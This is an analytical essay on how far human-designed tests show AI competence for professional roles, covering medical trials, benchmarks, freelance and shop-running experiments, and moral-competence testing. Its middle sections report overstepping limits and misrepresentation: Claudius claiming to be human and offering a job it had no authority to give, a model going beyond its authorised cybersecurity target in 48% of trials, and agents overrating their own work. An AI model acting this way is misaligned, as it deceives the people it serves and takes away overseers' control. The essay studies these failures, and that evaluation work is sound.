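A model may get better practice than a person at work whose results a program can check. The difference in feedback matters more in medicine. A rater who compares two answers about a surgical wound can say which seems better, but doesn't find out whether the patient was back in hospital ten days later. Developers could train models on what happened to patients if they could get the records and patients agreed. They would still have to work out which outcomes were due to the advice, as doctors do. Nobody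 has a similar remedy for a model's lack of an upbringing, but if the argument so far is right, good moral judgement matters more.

Someone who accepts Millikan's theory can still treat a model differently from Swampman. Papineau and Shea explain that, on her account, a learned ability gets its purpose from the learning mechanism that produced it. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, so the model's abilities have something like a purpose and can be said to fail.

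With AI systems, it is less clear whether the history belongs to a copy or to the system it was copied from. Stefik and Price point out that developers can copy what one system has learned into new ones, which then don't need the early learning. When a clinic starts up a new copy, that copy has never done anything, much like Clare's duplicate. It has all its abilities from the start, as if they were innate, although an earlier system acquired them through training, mostly on material written by people.

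However, the earlier system's record is useful evidence about the copy, because copying made them alike. Millikan notes that a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of each other's genes and face similar pressures. Copies of a model are even more alike than frogs are, so a copy's record in Leeds is good evidence about another copy in Bristol, provided both work from the same instructions and see similar patients and records.

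Her argument also shows why what we know about people is a poor guide to models. When a young doctor passes an examination on drug interactions, a licensing board can infer much else about her, because she grew up and trained much as thousands of earlier candidates did and so resembles them. A model with the same mark doesn't belong to that group. To learn whether the model will also detect that a blood test is out of date, the board would have to look at how models with similar marks have done with real patients.

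## What examinations designed for people show about AI systems

A model and a doctor may get the same examination mark for different reasons, so the mark may support different conclusions about what else each can do.

### Knowing something and showing it

The distinction between competence and performance goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated what a speaker knows about her language from how she uses that knowledge. A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" although she knows the past tense of "swim". Most readers stumble over the grammatical sentence "The patient the nurse the doctor trained treated recovered" because they run out of working memory, although they know every rule it follows. By contrast, someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they have never learned Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

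The psychologist Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines have largely neglected the distinction between performance and competence, which psychologists rely on when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they probably expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Separating performance from competence can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some vocabulary but never the grammar.

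Firestone proposes three remedies for unfair comparisons, each based on experiments with programs that label images:

1. **Constrain machines as nature constrains people.** Tiny changes to a photograph, too small for people to see, can make a program mistake one thing for another. One team made the programs view images through a simulated human retina. To turn a cat into a dog, the team then had to make changes that also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
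2. **Constrain people as designers constrain machines.** A program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose between "crossword puzzle" and labels such as "bagel", they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
3. **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy collapses. The programs' accuracy declined gradually, which looked like a deep difference. However, the researchers had chosen patches that suited people. With patches that suited the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed too.

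One difference remained even with these remedies. People needed six examples to learn one task that involved judging whether two shapes were the same, while the best program still performed close to chance after a million. The programs were much simpler than today's language models, but the remedies still apply. An examiner could take away a model's web search, give a doctor only the written case and allow one reply, or make sure the marking program gives a model credit for "mcg" as well as "micrograms".

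Firestone wants to know whether people and machines process information in similar ways, while a clinic wants to know which person or system will do the work well. Harding and Sharadin hold that failing with one prompt doesn't prove a system is unable to do a task, but if a clinic uses that prompt, the system will still fail. A developer can remove a constraint to learn what might be worth fixing, but a clinic needs to test with the constraints in place unless it can remove them too.

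### How much a pass tells us

A good score can also mislead. Suppose a licensing examination tests pharmacology but not whether candidates admit ignorance or notice that they have opened the wrong patient's record. Suppose also that half of all candidates are "sound", meaning they would handle these untested duties properly, and that 90% of the sound candidates pass.

Out of 1,000 people, 500 are sound and 450 of those pass. If 10% of the unsound people pass, that adds 50. A person who passes therefore has a 90% chance of being sound (450 of the 500 who pass).

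Now take 1,000 AI systems, of which 500 are again sound and 450 of those pass. If 70% of the unsound systems pass, that adds 350, and the chance that a system which passes is sound comes to

450 / (450 + 350) = 56%.

The probability that the candidate was sound was already 50% before the examination, so we learn very little from a pass. Sound candidates passed equally often in both groups, so the difference between the groups comes entirely from how often unsound candidates pass.

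More examinations of the same kind would help little. Each pass multiplies the odds that a system is sound by only 90/70, or about 1.3. Even if each examination provided independent evidence, a system would have to pass nine of them to provide as much evidence as one pass does for a person. Testing the untested duties directly would help much more. If 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones passed such a test, 405 sound systems and 35 unsound ones would pass both it and the original examination, so a system that passed both would have a 92% chance of being sound.

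These figures are invented, but there are reasons to expect unsound systems to pass more often than unsound people. The OECD's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* points out that people who design tests for humans take basic abilities for granted. They rarely test common sense, give no marks for "I don't know", and set the difficulty of questions by what people find hard. The chapter predates ChatGPT, and some of its examples are badly out of date, such as a program that could pass a school science test but couldn't say whether a watermelon folds. Its argument doesn't depend on them, because a test that leaves out common sense can't show whether a model has it.

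Researchers could replace the 70% with a measured figure by testing many systems on the duties the examination doesn't cover and finding what share of those that do poorly pass the examination. The measured figure might be much lower, and then a pass would mean nearly as much for a system as for a person.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Medical examination questions usually include a tidy description of the patient, but real patients have to describe themselves. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this matters in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). The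 researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without any human user. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives these results:

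| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using an AI model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* notes that they were worse than the control group at identifying conditions.

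The first column, on naming the condition, has attracted most of the attention, but the second, on where to seek care, matters more to patients, who can go to hospital without knowing the name of their illness. The models were mediocre at this even alone, and adding a user lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for naming the condition. A regulator who had seen only the 94.9% score for naming conditions would have overestimated the quality of the model's advice, even without a user involved.

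The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations closely. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room. Users often left out important facts, and the models often mixed good advice with bad. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to be the user's.

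Users' mistakes should count when judging a model's competence for a doctor's role, because getting the important facts out of a frightened or vague patient is part of the job. Excluding them may be right for Chomsky's kind of competence. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what history-taking has to close, and cites an old study of outpatients to show how much history-taking achieves. In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the one they finally accepted. A test that begins with a complete history therefore leaves out much of the doctor's work.

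The trial's participants described made-up illnesses, and people may give a better account of a pain they actually have. The trial also didn't include a group who described their symptoms to a doctor by text message. Doctors would surely have lost some accuracy that way too, so we can't tell from the trial how far the models fell short of them.

The models are also old. OpenAI told reporters that it had since retired the one in the trial and, citing internal data, that newer ones were significantly better at health questions. But *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a newer product, advised patients in more than half of the emergencies to seek care within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were about twelve times as high when family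 or friends played the symptoms down (a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. This suggests that the weakness with urgent cases didn't disappear with the older models, but only a repeat of the trial with current models and real users would show how much has improved. The Oxford team plans further studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

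Other trials suggest that the result depends on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. But *Exploring patient trust* describes a trial of 50 physicians whose diagnostic reasoning didn't improve significantly with a model, although the model did well alone. One possible explanation, which neither trial was designed to test, is that the students knew enough to use the model's suggestions but not enough to overrule them, while the physicians sometimes overruled good ones.

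Ordinary users may also be unable to tell good answers from bad. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate several models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all the models about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, but it is consistent with what the Oxford team saw in the conversations.

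### What benchmarks measure

Developers mostly compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. A benchmark has "construct validity" if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found weaknesses in nearly every one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so many reported differences between models could be noise. Just over half gave any evidence of construct validity.

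The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish only on their own websites, so it may not describe the best current practice. But one of its examples shows why even a good human examination can be a bad benchmark for AI systems. Candidates sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers. Human examinations also seldom repeat a question in different words, although small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

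The way people write a test can also create shortcuts like BERT's. In the OECD chapter's example, programs had to label a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The sentence writers had often created contradictions by adding a "not", so programs could do fairly well from the second sentence alone. An examiner can check for a similar problem in a multiple-choice medical exam by deleting the patient histories and leaving only the answer options. If a model still scores well above chance, it can earn part of its mark without using the histories.

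Models may also have been trained on the questions, a problem called contamination. This can happen unintentionally, because people post test questions online. When researchers tested models on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, scores dropped significantly. Bean and colleagues think contamination was probably the cause.

Suppose a model has already seen 40 of the 100 questions in an examination. It gets all 40 right but only 70% of the other 60, so it scores 82%. A clinic whose patients are all new to the model should expect it to be right only 70% of the time. Human candidates also practise on past papers, but few can memorise thousands of them.

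Contamination matters less when a question tests plain facts than when it tests whether the candidate can work something out, because a remembered answer doesn't show that ability. If the question is how often a patient on levothyroxine needs a blood test, it makes little difference that the model learned the answer from a past exam, since doctors learn it from textbooks.

Psychologists can check what a test measures even when nobody can observe the ability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that two tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and agree more closely than tests of different abilities do (discriminant validity). Researchers could use the same approach to compare doctors with models. In the research Epstein and Hundert reviewed, doctors with higher examination marks tended to prescribe more appropriately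 later. If models with higher marks turned out to be no better at noticing an out-of-date blood test, the examination would be measuring something narrower in models than in doctors. Such a study should compare models of similar general ability, since newer and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything.

### An inflated picture of people

Comparisons can also be unfair to machines. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) uses the name "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Some psychologists tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees through a plastic screen with a stranger, then attributed the difference in results to species. Buckner thinks critics of AI do something similar when they examine every fault in a machine but assume that people reason calmly and know their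 own motives.

One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that machines need far too much data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. Human vision works at roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. Her brain may also replay them many times while she sleeps, so Buckner would count tens of thousands of examples where we might count one.

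This narrows the gap but doesn't obviously close it. Lee Sedol would need to have replayed each of his games about two thousand times to match AlphaGo's total. But Buckner's more modest aim is to get critics to count both sides in the same way before they conclude that the two learn differently. He also objects to critics who say that a machine lacks "real" learning and then tighten the definition whenever a machine meets it. He doesn't discuss language, so applying his argument to chatbots takes it further than he did.

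Comparison with people is still a useful check on the Oxford trial. Nobody sent the messages about the "worst" and "terrible" headaches to nurses on a telephone advice line, and some nurses might also have found the second less alarming. The model's different answers may therefore not be the peculiarly mechanical failure they look like. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner says that opacity should count against these systems only if some obvious alternative does better, and the same rule seems fair for triage.

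Buckner's warning also applies to the invented examination results. They are based on the assumption that only 10% of unsound people pass, which may overrate both people and examiners. If 30% of unsound people pass, a person who passes has a 75% chance of being sound instead of 90%. That is still higher than the system's 56%, but the difference is much smaller.

Published comparisons often use a poor sample of people. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline, meaning a score from people who had done the same tasks. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that reports of machines beating people at language tasks sometimes didn't say how many people had taken part or how much they varied. One claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images rested on a single human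 annotator. The program would look better than it is if that annotator was bored, or worse if she was unusually good.

Poor reporting also affects marking, because people often grade the answers that no program can check. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that recent language research often omits basic details of how human evaluators worked. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that academic studies can underrate AI by testing old models, or the weaker versions of new ones. Careful trials are especially prone to this because they take so long. By the time the Oxford results appeared, the company behind one of the models had withdrawn it.

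### What a fair comparison needs

Cowley and colleagues ask researchers to allow for the differences between people and programs, give both the same or closely matched tasks, and follow the usual standards of psychological research, such as running a pilot and reporting how much people vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting the number of human participants, their field if they are described as experts, and the resources they had.

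For prescription renewals, such a comparison might work as follows. Researchers write 300 new requests and keep them offline so that no model can have trained on them. In 100 of the requests, they hide a problem, such as an old blood test or a contradiction in the record. Actors play the patients and mention certain facts only if asked. Forty clinicians who now handle renewals divide the requests among themselves, and a current version of the system handles all 300. Reviewers then judge each decision without knowing whether a clinician or the system made it. Finally, the researchers reword some of the requests and see which of the clinicians' and the system's decisions change.

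The researchers should report the spread of the clinicians' scores, and should report results on the ordinary requests separately from those on the 100 difficult ones, since an overall score can hide poor results on the difficult requests. They should also count how often each side said it didn't know, since an ordinary examination gives no credit for this.

It is less obvious whether the clinician and the model should have the same tools. A clinician can telephone the laboratory, while a model can search thousands of pages in seconds. Researchers should remove both advantages if they want to find out whether the two reason alike. To decide which should renew prescriptions, they should give each the tools it would have at work. Even then, the comparison covers only requests that take a few minutes each, so evidence about the rest of the role would have to come from trials of longer work.

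## Whether success at tasks adds up to filling a role

Nadia keeps the books for a small building firm. Entering an invoice, matching a payment and preparing a tax return are tasks, and someone can check the result of each. Her employer also relies on her for several things that lie between the tasks:

- She chooses what to do. Nobody asks her to find out why a supplier has sent two invoices for one delivery of bricks.
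- She notices her own mistakes, as when April's accounts won't balance because she mistyped a figure in March.
- She keeps within her authority. She can pay a bill for £500, but needs the owner's signature for £5,000.
- She hands work over. Before a holiday, she tells her stand-in which customers pay late and which dispute is still open.
- She is as careful in November as she was in February.

Her employer could add any of these to her list of tasks afterwards, such as "look for duplicate invoices", but the list still won't include the next thing nobody expected.

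### How errors add up in long work

Suppose a piece of work has twenty steps, a system gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that every step goes right is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%. If the system catches and corrects three-quarters of its errors, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

| Steps | No errors caught | Three in four errors caught |
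|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% |

The table is too pessimistic about real work because many errors do little harm. But it also treats errors as independent, whereas a bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule gets every affected entry wrong. She is also unlikely to catch these errors by rereading her work, since she still misunderstands the rule.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how success declines as work gets longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often to meet it. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of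 about nine minutes. The model would fail at about half of all ten-hour tasks, though an employer might take "ten hours" to mean that it can be left alone for a day.

The strongest models have now reached the end of this scale. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and 16 hours is only two days of Nadia's work.

### Documents that professionals hand in

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested whether models can produce the documents, spreadsheets and slides that professionals hand in. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, though some could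 probably guess. (Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

At the launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5, it reported 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. This is a large improvement, even if experts are somewhat inconsistent judges (they agreed with each other 71% of the time).

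In each of these tasks, however, somebody had already decided what needed doing and collected the files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The tasks also excluded work that requires conversation or a lot of tacit knowledge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but don't think high scores would imply that AI could automate whole professions.

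A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Experts who reexamined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost judged about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so up to 2% of all its work was catastrophic. At that rate, someone who finishes one piece of work a day would produce a catastrophic one about every ten weeks. The researchers report no such rating for the professionals, who must also have made some serious mistakes.

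Somebody therefore has to check the work. In the study, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a finished one. If an expert had a newer model do the work and had to redo only 15% of it, she would spend about 170 minutes per task. That is less than half the time she would take to do the task herself, but she would spend nearly two thirds of it checking.

### Complete freelance projects

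*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on complete commissions instead. Its 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers, come from fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and took people 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

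When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These were still the top three scores in late July 2026.

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on one test and satisfies a client 6.3% of the time on the other. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the gap. Models still fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and easily do others that take a person hours. METR's kind of measure doesn't work on these projects because it depends on longer work being harder.

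The type of work seems to matter more. Many of the projects require someone to operate design software and look critically at the result. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. So a low score on this index is partly evidence that models are still bad at certain tasks, and only partly evidence about what a role requires beyond its tasks. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client, although finding out what the client wants is a large part of a freelancer's job.

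The human standard also makes people look more reliable than they are. The index includes only projects that a professional completed successfully, so people score 100% by design. In practice, freelancers sometimes miss deadlines or misread the brief, and nobody has measured how often a second freelancer, given the same files, would satisfy the evaluators.

The newer tests also gave the models more help. AI agents overrated their own work, so the testers added a separate AI critic that inspects each piece and sends it back for revision. This improved the results, which fits the calculation about catching errors. But an AI critic can miss a lot. When the testers tried an AI judge in place of the human evaluators, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. The critic, better software and larger budgets probably account for some of the rise from 2.5% to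 15.8%.

### Running a shop

A shopkeeper doesn't get a brief for each task. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), a project by Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. The system, which staff called Claudius, lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

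In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Written procedures also supported the inexperienced nurses on the surgical units Gordon studied.

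Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic appointed a second AI system, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving things away. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both systems ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

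The worst lapses concerned authority and people's claims about themselves. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, although it had no power to hire anyone, and offered $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Most human shopkeepers would have known who their boss was. The two systems also nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids, though few human shopkeepers would have known that.

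Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafés. A system called Luna runs one of the stores, in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff successfully but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of a café where the system ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

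Funny failures are more likely to be reported than routine successes, so these stories may not be representative. The trial also had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and a new manager whose customers kept trying to trick her might have lost money as well. Anthropic kept changing the system during the second phase, so the trial doesn't show how reliable any one version would be over several months.

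### Open research questions

A researcher has to decide which experiments are worth doing and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

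They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had nevertheless reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering except for one technical fault that people had to fix. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' mistakes were mainly poor decisions. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, found that they failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

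An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents should have started again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. The calculation about long work counts an error as caught only if somebody also corrects it, and the agents didn't correct these. A person can also fail this way, especially after months of work on an idea, but these agents had worked on theirs for only a few days.

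The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study did not test human researchers under the same six-day limit, and many good ones would have failed to produce an acceptable paper in that time. The agents' unused budget and abandoned plans are better evidence of poor judgement than their low grades.

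To check that the result didn't depend on one model, the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and could do nothing for the nearly 100 hours that remained.

### Keeping within authority

If Nadia pays a £5,000 bill without the owner's signature, she has done her job badly even if the bill was correct. The owner relies on the limit to know which payments to check, and if she ignores it when she feels sure, he has to check them all. Keeping within authority is therefore part of competence for a role. A good nurse may still exceed her authority in an emergency and report it at once, but she has to recognise that she is exceeding it, which Claudius apparently failed to do when it offered someone a job.

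More capable systems have more ways to exceed their authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of what models do when a cybersecurity task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that customers get, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test is OpenAI's own, and a model that never exceeds its authority in a test may still do so at work. A system that exceeds its authority in one job out of a hundred has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a lapse.

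In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly shelved a highly capable model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, but it seems to have treated this failure as a serious defect regardless of how well the model did its tasks.

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) makes authority part of the description of competence. Anyone who claims that a medical AI system is competent has to specify eight things. Five describe the work: the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the professional role. The other three are whose reasoning the system engages with, at what stage of that reasoning, and with how much authority. Its authority can range from monitoring a person's reasoning to adding to it or replacing it.

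One system can have different authority for different parts of a job. In one example, a patient with a history of irregular heartbeat wears a patch that records the heart's rhythm. The system processes the signal by itself, but it only advises the clinician on how urgent an abnormal rhythm is, and it must ask for confirmation before sending an ambulance. Each change of authority is also a handover, so the next person or program needs the information in a usable form. A staged licence could list these combinations of task and authority one by one.

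Safavi-Naini and colleagues also claim that success in one combination is very weak evidence about another. This would be a serious problem, because their categories give about 800 million combinations for the clinical work alone. A regulator who tested one every second would need 25 years to test them all.

A large number of combinations doesn't make each one a separate ability. There are infinitely many sums, but a teacher can learn a great deal about whether a child can add from a few hundred well-chosen ones. A system that renews thyroid prescriptions safely in one clinic will probably do fairly well in a similar clinic, but its success is much weaker evidence of how it would do in an emergency department. Researchers have to measure how far success carries over in each case.

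### Whether the gap is closing

There are two possible explanations for why these systems succeed at tasks but have trouble with anything like a whole role. One is that choosing work, correcting mistakes and respecting limits require more of the same abilities that tasks do, so the gap will close as models improve. The other is that a role requires a different kind of ability, so a system could do every task perfectly and still be unable to fill a role.

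The recent trend favours the view that the gap is closing. The best score on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and the office shop stopped losing money most weeks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks, and found that AI has mostly improved steadily and broadly, with few sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. However, these were all text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and someone who thinks the gap is a difference in kind would also expect scores on them to rise.

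The two readings imply different results when people withdraw their help. If the gap is closing, newer models' performance should drop less when instructions are vague, and they should need fewer written procedures and outside critics. A stronger model with the same budget and tools as Kirgis and colleagues' agents should abandon a failing idea sooner than they did. If the gap is a difference in kind, task scores will keep rising, but the old failures will return whenever people stop briefing the models, giving them procedures and rescuing them.

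The trials so far can't settle this, because the shop and freelance tests both changed the tools along with the models. The research trial used two models from different companies, so its failures weren't limited to one developer's models, but it doesn't show whether those failures will last. No such trial could refute someone who thinks a role requires answerability or moral understanding, because that person could accept that a system behaves perfectly and still deny that it fills the role.

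A better experiment would change only the model. Andon Labs, for example, could run the same shop for six months with each new model, using the same tools, instructions and starting money, while a human manager ran a similar shop next door. The researchers would record how often somebody had to step in and how serious each problem was. If interventions fell from ten a week to one as models improved, the gap would be closing, at least for shops. If they stayed at ten a week while the same models' scores on separate tasks approached 100%, that would be good evidence that the models lacked something other than skill at tasks. The human manager would occasionally need help too, and how often she did would set the standard for the models.

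## Whether moral competence in AI systems can be measured

Andon Labs can count how often somebody has to step in at an AI-run shop. It is harder to find out whether the AI system would be fair to a confused customer, and whether it would do so because she was confused or only because it had seen a similar story in training. The system's reason matters to anyone who thinks, as Hills does, that moral understanding includes grasping why an act is right.

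In February 2026 Julia Haas and ten co-authors, some of them from Google DeepMind, published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether AI systems have moral competence. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained the plan to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. A system shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate output. It has moral competence if it produces that output because of the considerations that make it appropriate. This distinction is much like Chomsky's. Haas and her co-authors think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale, for example if hospitals used it to help allocate organs. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

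### Three obstacles to a good test

A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Haas and her co-authors call the facsimile problem. Models have probably trained on the moral tests that psychologists wrote for people, and on commentary about the answers. Haas and her co-authors therefore call for new questions that a model can't answer by guessing what people usually say. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a baby, who will be the son's half-sibling. A model trained on a lot of text about incest and little about cases like this might condemn it as incest.

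A second obstacle is that a moral question involves many relevant considerations and many irrelevant details. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas et al. want testers to vary both kinds of detail, as well as the wording and format. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

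The last obstacle is that people disagree about morality. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' verdicts matched people's on dilemmas where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models didn't reflect the range of opinion and relied on fewer values. Haas and her co-authors suggest an international effort to write tests for different cultures, and don't think a clever question can solve the problem. The problem is smaller for a role than for general moral advice, because laws and professional codes settle some of the disagreements. For example, a nurse in Manchester has to follow British confidentiality rules even if she disagrees with them.

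### One test item in five versions

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to answer messages. On a Tuesday, a man asks which medicines his wife takes. Her record doesn't mention sharing information with anyone, so the system should decline and offer to ask her. The tester then changes one thing at a time:

| Change | What a competent system does |
|---|---|
| The message arrives on a Monday | Declines, as before |
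| The wife has signed a form that lets her husband discuss her medicines | Tells him |
| She is unconscious, and the paramedics with him need to know | Tells them |
| Her record says that she has left him and is afraid of him | Declines, doesn't offer to contact her for him, and alerts the staff |

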